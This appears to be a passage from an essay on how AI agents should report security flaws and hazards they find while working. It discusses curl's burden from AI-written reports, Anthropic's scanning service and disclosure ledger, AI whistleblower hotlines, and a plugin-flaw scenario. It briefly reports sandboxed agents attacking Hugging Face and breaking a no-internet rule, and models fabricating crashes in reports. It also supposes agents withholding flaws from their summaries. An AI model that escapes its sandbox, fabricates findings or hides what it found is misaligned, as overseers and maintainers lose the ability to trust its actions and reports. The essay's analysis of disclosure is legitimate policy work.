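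Even a company that relayed reports conscientiously would have to choose which to send first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects to Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model because a private company with limited staff was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and people with no say would suffer the consequences of anything it missed. If the relay covered every user's session, the company would have to make many more such decisions.

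It would also cover only models that run on their developer's servers, since no developer monitors a model that runs on a shopkeeper's own computer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting partly because people can now run capable models on their own machines. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread.

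### Writing to the vendor directly

Only the plugin's makers can repair it, so the most direct answer is for the agent to write to them itself. It can do so seconds after finding the flaw, with all the details available, and the report doesn't depend on whether the owner cares or whether an AI company has time. In Vilius's service, which is based on this idea, agents submit their findings and the makers of the affected tools hear about them without a researcher having to look for an email address.

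Krebs on Security (2026) relays a report that an agent found a bug in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posted it to a forum where other agents wrote and installed a patch. This was full disclosure, and it turned out well because the readers could repair the site. If the web shop's agent posted the plugin's flaw publicly, readers could use it to read the shops' orders but couldn't update the thousands of shops affected.

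A private email avoids that danger, but the vendor may never read it. Neil (2026) observes that open-source maintainers often don't know how to handle AI-generated reports, or whether they want to, and that the quality varies greatly. A contributor to another oss-security message (Openwall, 2026) claimed that many projects now discard AI-generated submissions, especially invalid ones. According to another message in the thread (Openwall, 2026), curl, a widely used program for transferring data, cancelled its bug bounty because of such reports. These are maintainers' impressions, not counts. But if they are even roughly right, maintainers are unlikely to pay attention to a good report from an unknown agent, and each bad report makes them less likely to pay attention to the next good one.

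Direct reports would make this problem worse because agents don't coordinate. If a thousand copies of one model found the same flaw, they would send a thousand emails with slightly different wording, and somebody would have to work out that they all described the same flaw.

The agent also cannot always judge whether the vendor is the right recipient. Freund did not report the xz backdoor to the project's maintainers because the evidence pointed to one of them, Jia Tan. An agent that automatically followed the vendor-first rule would have sent its report to the suspect.

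The last difficulty is confidentiality. A useful report describes how the flaw appeared, which may reveal that the owner's shop is vulnerable, what else it runs and who her customers are, and she hasn't agreed to share any of that. If she approves the message first, most of this difficulty disappears, and the vendor gets a report from a paying customer it can still reach next month.

### An independent body

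An independent recipient is most useful when the agent has reason to distrust everyone else it could tell about the flaw. The user may be the wrongdoer, the vendor may want to hide it, and the AI developer may be embarrassed by how its agent found the flaw.

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) described two new hotlines through which AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt runs one of them. He is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. On his profile page, he invites AIs to contact him there and asks people not to. He also publishes encryption keys so that AIs can write messages only he can read. The same keys appear on the hotline's website and in his GitHub profile, and he warns AIs not to trust them if the copies differ. This helps stop an impostor from collecting reports meant for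 him.

Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d'autres IA* (2026) says that in tests, some AI systems already notice and report when other systems cheat or behave suspiciously. It also raises doubts about how this mutual surveillance might affect cooperation between agents.

A hotline of this kind might have helped during the Hugging Face attack. Some of the agents recognised that the attack might be unauthorised, and one message to a person outside the group could have reached Greenblatt well before an outage alerted OpenAI's staff. But those agents were supposed to have no internet access, so a well-behaved agent would have had to break the same rule as the attackers to reach the hotline. A channel inside the sandbox to the company's own staff would have suited them better.

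The hotlines are poorly suited to the payment plugin's flaw because it is a programmer's mistake, not another agent's misconduct. Greenblatt can't repair it or order anyone else to. An agent that sent him details from the owner's system would also be disclosing them without authorisation, which both Anthropic's and OpenAI's instructions discourage. And he has no obvious way to tell an AI from a person pretending to be one, although a false report would matter less if he checked it before acting.

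Most other independent schemes take reports from companies. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), its members would have to disclose certain mishaps with agents and record them in detail. These disclosures and records could greatly help investigators, but an agent would still have to report through its company.

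Existing legal duties to report have gaps too. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that Californian officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI concludes that current regimes don't reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents or learns from them.

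For an ordinary software flaw, the best independent body to tell is probably still a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which already knows how to pass reports to vendors. A person would normally have to send the report and answer questions about it, so the agent would still need to go through the user or the AI developer.

### Four versions of the plugin's flaw

The best recipient depends on small details of the case. The table applies each answer to four versions of the web shop example. Its judgments are inferences from the rules and evidence above, since no developer has published instructions this specific.

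| Situation | User only | AI developer as relay | Vendor directly | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop can fix the flaw | Enough | Adds a possible leak and no benefit | The plugin's makers have nothing to fix | Not needed |
| Only the plugin's makers can fix it | Protects one shop | Useful if the owner does nothing | Necessary, with the owner's approval | A coordinator, if the makers don't answer |
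| The flaw is in a stranger's site | She can't fix it and might misuse it | Useful if its staff can identify the site's owner | Necessary, with few details going to the user | A coordinator, if there is no contact |
| The owner wants silence or wants to exploit the flaw | Protects nobody else | The best option, if her terms of service allow it | May break a confidence or accuse her wrongly | Helpful in principle, but hard to authorise |

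In the simplest version, a previous contractor disabled the plugin's check on this site. The owner can have it restored, or the agent could restore it if she agrees. The agent should still tell her, because she may need to find out whether anyone has already read her customers' orders.

When only the plugin's makers can fix the flaw, the vendor-first rule conflicts with loyalty to the user. The rule is meant to protect the customers of every shop that uses the plugin, while loyalty requires the agent to serve the shop's owner and leave decisions about her business to her. For human finders, the usual answer is that they own the information and may do as they like with it. An agent can hardly claim this, because it found the flaw in the owner's system while working for her and has no interest of its own in the matter.

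It therefore seems better to treat the owner as the finder under the rule, and the agent as her tool. She should then tell the vendor before anyone else. The agent's job is to inform her, explain that only the vendor can repair the plugin, and offer to send the report. Telling her first is then no longer an exception to the rule, which removes most of the conflict. A contractor who tells a client about a flaw before writing to the vendor does much the same.

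Some conflict remains if she says no. She may have a good reason, such as a plan to call the plugin's makers herself in the morning, or she may just want to avoid any fuss. The agent usually can't tell which. Under Anthropic's instructions, it would voice its concern and respect her decision. Developers should admit that this loyalty can leave thousands of other shops exposed for longer.

A relay could reduce that drawback without betraying the user, if the developer's terms said from the start that it may report flaws in other companies' software without naming her. She would then know the limits of the agent's confidentiality before she gave it access. If she discovered the relay only afterwards, she and everyone who heard about it would have a reason to choose a different agent.

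Now suppose the flaw is in someone else's site. The agent looks at a rival shop to see why its checkout is faster, and a link on the rival's public help page opens a real customer's order. The owner the agent works for has much less claim to secrecy, because the information didn't come from her systems. But she can't repair the rival's site, and she has an obvious motive to misuse what she learns. The agent could tell her that the site exposes private data, offer to write to the rival, and say that it is leaving out how to open the orders. Withholding those details isn't dishonest as long as the agent doesn't pretend they don't exist.

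The agent still needs permission to send a message in its owner's name. Operators could give it in advance through a standing instruction that lets the agent send a short factual warning to a site's published security address. That would cover most such cases, and the owner wouldn't have to decide whether to help a competitor.

If the owner asks the agent to keep quiet about a flaw in her own shop, the agent can leave it out of a newsletter or a sales page. It shouldn't write a security statement that says the shop has no known weaknesses. Her request limits what the agent volunteers, but doesn't permit it to deceive customers or an auditor.

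In a larger company, the person who gives the agent its task may not speak for the whole business. *AIs as Whistleblowers* considers an agent that reports evidence of misconduct through its company's internal channel without telling the user. A one-person web shop has no such channel. In a company that has one, an agent told by an employee to hide the flaw from the security team could report it through that channel to people with a right to know, without exposing anything to outsiders. This would fit Anthropic's instructions if the company had authorised the agent to use the channel for this purpose.

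If the owner wants to exploit the flaw, perhaps to copy other shops' customer lists, the agent should refuse. That may not stop her, since she can try another model, as Madhavapeddy did when Claude Fable refused his experiment. Outsiders have the strongest claim to a warning in this case, but a mistaken report would also do the owner the most harm. "See how many orders you can open" could come from a criminal or from a worried shopkeeper trying to measure the damage. Staff at the AI developer could read the whole session, ask her what she meant and warn the plugin's makers about the flaw without accusing her of anything. An agent that sends an email in the middle of a task can't do this nearly as well.

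## How soon should an AI agent report, and how sure must it be?

An AI agent should usually tell its user about a suspected flaw straight away, even if the agent is far from certain. A report to the vendor should normally wait until somebody has confirmed the flaw, because a false alarm burdens a vendor much more than it burdens the user.

Checking first makes a report more reliable, but a real flaw stays open in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the flaw is real, F the cost of a false report to the person who receives it, and L the extra harm if that person hears about a real flaw only after the check. Reporting at once costs (1 − p) × F on average, and checking first costs p × L. Reporting at once is better if

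p > F / (F + L)

Suppose a false alarm takes one minute of the web shop owner's time, and hearing about a real flaw a day earlier is worth an hour to her. The agent should then tell her if there is more than about a 2% chance that the flaw is real. The plugin's makers might spend four hours on a false report. If hearing about a real flaw a day earlier is worth eight hours to them, the agent should be at least one-third sure before it reports to them. These figures are invented, but the threshold for telling the vendor will usually be much higher than the threshold for telling the user.

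The formula assumes that a check will show whether the flaw is real. Often the agent can't make one, because opening more orders on a live site could mean entering strangers' accounts without permission, and waiting won't make it any surer. But the owner can create two test customers, place an order as one of them and let the agent try to open it as the other. That takes about ten minutes and exposes nobody's data, so telling her early is often the quickest way to find out whether the flaw is real.

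### What reports cost the people who receive them

The curl project has kept unusually open records of this burden. It started a bug bounty in April 2019, and in 2025 people began sending it long, confident, AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, examined one of these reports in a talk in October (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the model had made up both the crash and the debugging session. The share of reports that curl confirmed fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU.

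LWN, a news site about Linux, lists the remedies Stenberg tried first. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg (2026) announced in January, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, that the payments would stop at the end of the month. Curl's current policy still offers no rewards.

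Since then the false reports have almost disappeared, but the total has kept growing. By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Ending the payments may have helped, but people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better models probably helped more. Models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026 (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

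Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that ignoring everything an AI model wrote, as some people still advise him to do, would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. He still finds the AI-written reports much too long.

Accurate reports have turned out to be a heavier burden than false ones. Stenberg told his October audience that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. The repair is usually quick. Later that month, about ten reports a day arrived for several days, according to his weekly email of 24 October 2026. At three hours each, ten reports would take 30 hours to assess, which is a day's work for nearly four full-time people.

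The project responded by giving up most of its secrecy. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help to assess the reports and check the repairs. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. The new policy is close to what Bachmeyer proposed in the spring, but curl decides by severity, whether or not AI found the flaw. The change affects most reports, because over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity.

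Smaller projects have had the same trouble. Willison quotes rclone's Nick Craig-Wood as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month this summer, about 240 times the earlier rate. About 75% of the reports contained something that needed attention, so even a perfect filter for false reports would have left him with about 30.

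A false report also does more harm when there is a backlog, because every real flaw behind it in the queue has to wait longer. An agent can't see the queue, so it may correctly judge that a report is worth an hour of a maintainer's time on an ordinary day, but send it in a week when forty others arrive.

### A real bug may not be a vulnerability

On 5 November, curl received 45 findings in one batch from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, which the project had joined. Anthropic's analysis rated one finding medium severity and the other 44 low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. They found that the last one had the problem backwards and that its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

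Anthropic's own figures look far better, mainly because they measure something else. The table compares several published rates.

| Reports | What counts as valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| curl, before the bounty ended | Confirmed vulnerability | Under 5% |
| curl, spring 2026 | Confirmed vulnerability | 15–16% |
| rclone, summer 2026 | Something that needs attention | About 75% |
| Claude's findings reviewed by outside firms, to November 2026 | Real flaw, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix | 94.2% |
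| OSS Scanner's 45 findings in curl | Confirmed vulnerability | 11% |
| OSS Scanner's 45 findings in curl | Any real bug | 91% |

The last two rows describe the same 45 findings. The model had found a real fault in the code in nearly every case, but it was usually wrong to report the fault as a security problem. Some of the gap exists because curl recently raised its standard for calling a flaw a vulnerability. The outside firms also work on the most serious findings first, so their 94.2% may not hold for minor ones.

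An agent should therefore state separately how sure it is that a fault exists and how sure it is that someone could do harm with it. In the web shop, the agent may be certain that an order page showed a stranger's name but much less certain that an ordinary customer could open that page, and a single confidence figure would hide that difference. Claude Security, a scanning product Anthropic sells to organisations, already reports its confidence that a flaw is real separately from the flaw's severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*.

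The finding that had the problem backwards also shows the risk of silent repairs. If the agent misunderstands the plugin's check and rewrites it without telling anyone, it may open an order page that was closed before.

### Filters before a report goes out

Anthropic's main filter is human review by six outside security firms, which reproduce each finding and judge its severity. Reviewers also check whether a fix already exists, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

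This is slow. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws, rejecting 367 (about 6%) and confirming 6,009. They had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that nobody would fix, but Anthropic says many real ones were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. If only 6% of candidates are false, a review that only removed false alarms would mostly delay accurate reports. The experience with curl suggests that a reviewer's judgement of severity is more useful to a maintainer than the removal of false alarms.

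Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the firms' independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. These findings make up 63% of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by that date, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives.

Repairs still lag far behind disclosures. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had disclosed, or 6%. By November that share had doubled, but the number of flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

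Labels are another filter, and they take less work. Anthropic marks reports of AI-found flaws as such and says where any suggested patch came from. curl's declaration form failed because people who wanted a bounty had a reason to lie on it, whereas a company that sends thousands of reports under its own name has more to lose by lying. But a maintainer can't judge from a label alone how far to trust a report. Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* asks reporters to add the instructions they gave the model, the exact version of the code it examined, the number of attempts and whether anyone verified the result independently. These details matter because polished prose can hide failed attempts and make a guess look like a fact.

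Anthropic also agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using. eWeek reported that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Pacing protects the maintainer, but the flaws remain in the software while the reports sit in Anthropic's queue. Pacing also requires a single sender to negotiate with. Thousands of shop owners whose agents find flaws in the same plugin can't agree on a pace unless their reports go through a common relay.

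Maintainers who enrol in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* get the model's findings as soon as a scan finishes, with no human review. Anthropic recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Anthropic was sensible to exempt these unconfirmed findings from its new disclosure deadlines, because a deadline would force volunteers to check a machine's guesses under threat of publication. But a real flaw among the findings could then go unfixed indefinitely. Someone at Anthropic could solve this by confirming the serious ones, which would presumably bring them under the ordinary deadlines.

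The security company VulnCheck objects in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the service shifts validation work from Anthropic to maintainers. This is right, though maintainers have to sign up for the service. Stenberg wrote in November that curl might reconsider if the findings stayed so trivial. Another 25 have since arrived, all rated low. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026, curl has put them off until after its next release.

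### Proving what someone knew, and when

A finder who keeps a flaw private may later want to prove when she knew about it. Anthropic uses hashes for this. A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length, in this case 128 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and there is no practical way to recover the document from the string or write another document that produces the same string.

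Anthropic records each finding in a file with a fixed format, which includes the project, the code version, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. It first publishes only the file's hash, in a public ledger. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file too, and anyone can check that the file's hash matches the one in the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic had exactly that description when it published the hash.

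The description needs to be long or partly random. If the web shop's agent hashed only the plugin's name and the words "order numbers not checked", an attacker could hash thousands of likely sentences until one produced the same hash. Adding a long random number to the file would prevent this.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. The commitment date in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can verify only the day somebody else saw or archived the hash. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, and the last three came on 26 August, 2 October and 2 November, so independent proof may be several weeks late. Sending each hash to an outside time-stamping service on the same day would remove most of this delay.

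The ledger can make some withholding by Anthropic visible. It lists findings that Anthropic plans to report but hasn't yet, without naming the project. If an entry keeps that status for six months, anyone can see that Anthropic has known about something for that long. Once Anthropic reveals the finding, the maintainers can check how long they waited to hear about it. But Anthropic chooses what to enter, and the ledger's 7,349 entries are far fewer than Anthropic's candidate findings. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry without revealing the finding, although the hash remains visible.

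The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in November. In Anthropic's glossary, a duplicate is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise doesn't support VulnCheck's inference that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The figure is still a useful warning for anyone who wants to combine reports from many agents, because even a company with one central list took months to notice that it had counted so many flaws twice.

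Hashes are much less useful against an agent that keeps a flaw to itself, since it would be unlikely to publish a hash of what it was hiding. The operator's software would have to hash every session's log automatically and send the hash to an outsider. If the plugin's flaw later became public, an investigator could ask for the log and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. A log in which the agent describes the flaw in its working notes but omits it from its summary would be good evidence of withholding. If the flaw appears nowhere in the log, a hash can't show whether the agent noticed it.

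The operator should remove strangers' personal details before computing the hash. If it deletes them afterwards, the log no longer matches the hash, and a legitimate deletion looks like tampering.

### The payment plugin's flaw as a timeline

Here is how an agent could handle the flaw in the payment plugin, assuming the owner cooperates and the plugin's makers have a private address for reports. The times are examples.

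| Time | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Work starts on the slow checkout | Agent |
| 10:07 | An order page shows a stranger's name, and the agent opens no more orders | Agent |
| 10:08 | The owner gets a short message about it | Agent |
| 10:20 | The checkout is faster, and the session ends with a record of the finding and a draft report | Agent |
| 11:00 | Two test customers confirm the flaw, and the owner switches the plugin off | Owner, with a new session if she wants one |
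| 11:30 | The report goes to the plugin's makers, with a proposed publication date | Owner |
| Day 15 | If nobody has replied, a coordinator gets the case | Owner |
| Day 30 | The details become public, or the makers get more time | Owner or coordinator |

The agent stops looking at orders once it sees one that belongs to a stranger, but it may go on reading the plugin's code, which the owner has let it see. If the code doesn't check who is asking for an order, the flaw is much more likely to be real, and the agent has learned this without touching anyone's data.

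The agent should send its message at 10:08 rather than wait for the final summary. It could say that one order page showed a name it didn't recognise and that the plugin may not be checking who asks for an order, though the agent's administrator account could also explain it. It should add that it has seen this once and tried nothing further. The owner can judge that in a minute, whereas a five-page report with a severity score would take her much longer and imply more certainty than the evidence supports.

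Between 10:08 and 10:20 the agent is still changing the shop's code, and it could easily leak the flaw in its change descriptions, code comments or test names. If the shop's repository is public, a test called "stranger can open order" is enough of a hint for the automated watchers that Madhavapeddy described. The agent should also keep the flaw out of any public issue tracker, unless the project's policy asks for public reports, as curl's now does for minor flaws. If the agent can't tell how serious a flaw is, it should report it privately.

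Even private channels can leak. GitHub's private reporting sends out the whole report by email, and Stenberg (2026) complained in *curl security moves again* that projects can't turn this off. curl doesn't accept reports by email because the project loses track of them. So the draft report should go through whichever channel the plugin's makers name.

The record at 10:20 should contain the plugin's version, the time, the page, what the agent did and what it chose not to test. It should leave out the stranger's name. The agent needs to save the record where the owner can find it, because the agent may not remember this session in the next one. If the owner wants proof of the date, she can send a hash of the record to an outside party.

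### Who keeps a 30-day deadline?

The agent in this example stops running after twenty minutes. On day 3 the plugin's makers may ask a question, and on day 28 they may ask for another two weeks. Somebody has to read those messages and decide how to respond. Somebody also has to watch the logs, because if they show a stranger paging through orders on day 10, the right deadline may shrink to a week.

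Software can track a thirty-day deadline and start a new agent session on the day it expires. The new agent could read the record and check whether a patch exists, but it would still need access to the owner's mail and permission to publish. A person or an organisation would also have to take responsibility for the deadline, because enforcing it could make the details public while thousands of shops were still exposed.

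The curl project stopped handling vulnerability reports for July 2026 and asked finders to come back in August. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, recalls ignoring the one report that somebody sent to his private address. A human researcher could set a reminder and try again, but if an agent tried to report on 3 July and then ended its session, nobody would try again unless the agent had handed the task to someone.

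Separate deadlines would also conflict. If a hundred agents found the same flaw on different days and each set its own 30-day deadline, the plugin's makers would have a hundred dates to track, even though the flaw would become public as soon as the first deadline expired.

A shop owner may not want to manage a disclosure for a month either. She can pass the case to a coordinator, or to the AI developer if it offers a relay. Otherwise she can report the flaw without a deadline and leave the rest to the plugin's makers. That puts less pressure on them, but it is better than announcing a deadline that nobody will keep. Even Anthropic, which has a team for this work, let some serious findings run past its 90-day limit.

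### A disabled gas alarm

Suppose a property company asks an agent to add up last year's maintenance costs for a block of flats. In the logs, the agent finds that an electrician disabled the boiler room's gas alarm in March because dust from building work kept setting it off. The logs have no later entry about switching it back on.

The agent can't be sure that the alarm is still off, since someone may have turned it back on without recording it. But a false report would only send the caretaker on a five-minute walk to the boiler room, while people could die if the alarm is off and the agent doesn't report it. In the formula, L is so much larger than F that even a small chance that the alarm is off justifies a report. The agent should tell its user before it finishes adding up the costs.

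However, people will switch off an agent that warns them about every gap in a maintenance log, just as the electrician switched off the alarm because it had sounded too often for no reason. The agent should interrupt people about a missing entry for a gas alarm, but it can put a missing entry for a hallway light in the summary.

There is no need for an embargo, because there is usually no attacker to hide the hazard from, and publicity doesn't make a gas leak more likely. In Rescorla's calculation, Cpub, the harm from attacks that follow publication, is practically zero, so a report is worthwhile if there is any real chance of harm without it. There is also no reason to wait for a repair before warning people, since residents who know about the alarm can borrow a portable detector that evening.

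Telling more people about the plugin's flaw made a leak more likely, but telling more people about the alarm can make it more likely that someone checks it. If three people each have an even chance of checking, and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. In practice, each may assume that another has already gone, so the warning should ask one named person to check. The agent would still normally start with its user, as it would for a software flaw, but it should urge her to pass the warning on rather than keep it quiet.

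Somebody has to follow up on a gas alarm within hours, so a month's deadline is far too long. An agent whose session ends at 10:20 won't know whether the caretaker went to check. The operator's software could keep the warning open until a person marks it as dealt with, and call an emergency contact if nobody does so within an hour.

Some physical hazards do involve an attacker. The agent might learn from the log that the door code for a chemical store no longer works and the door stays unlocked. The site's staff should hear about this at once, but the public should not. Or the agent might discover that anyone on the internet can switch off a certain model of gas alarm. The people in the building need to know immediately that they can't rely on the alarm. The method for switching it off should go privately to the manufacturer, which has to repair every alarm of that model.
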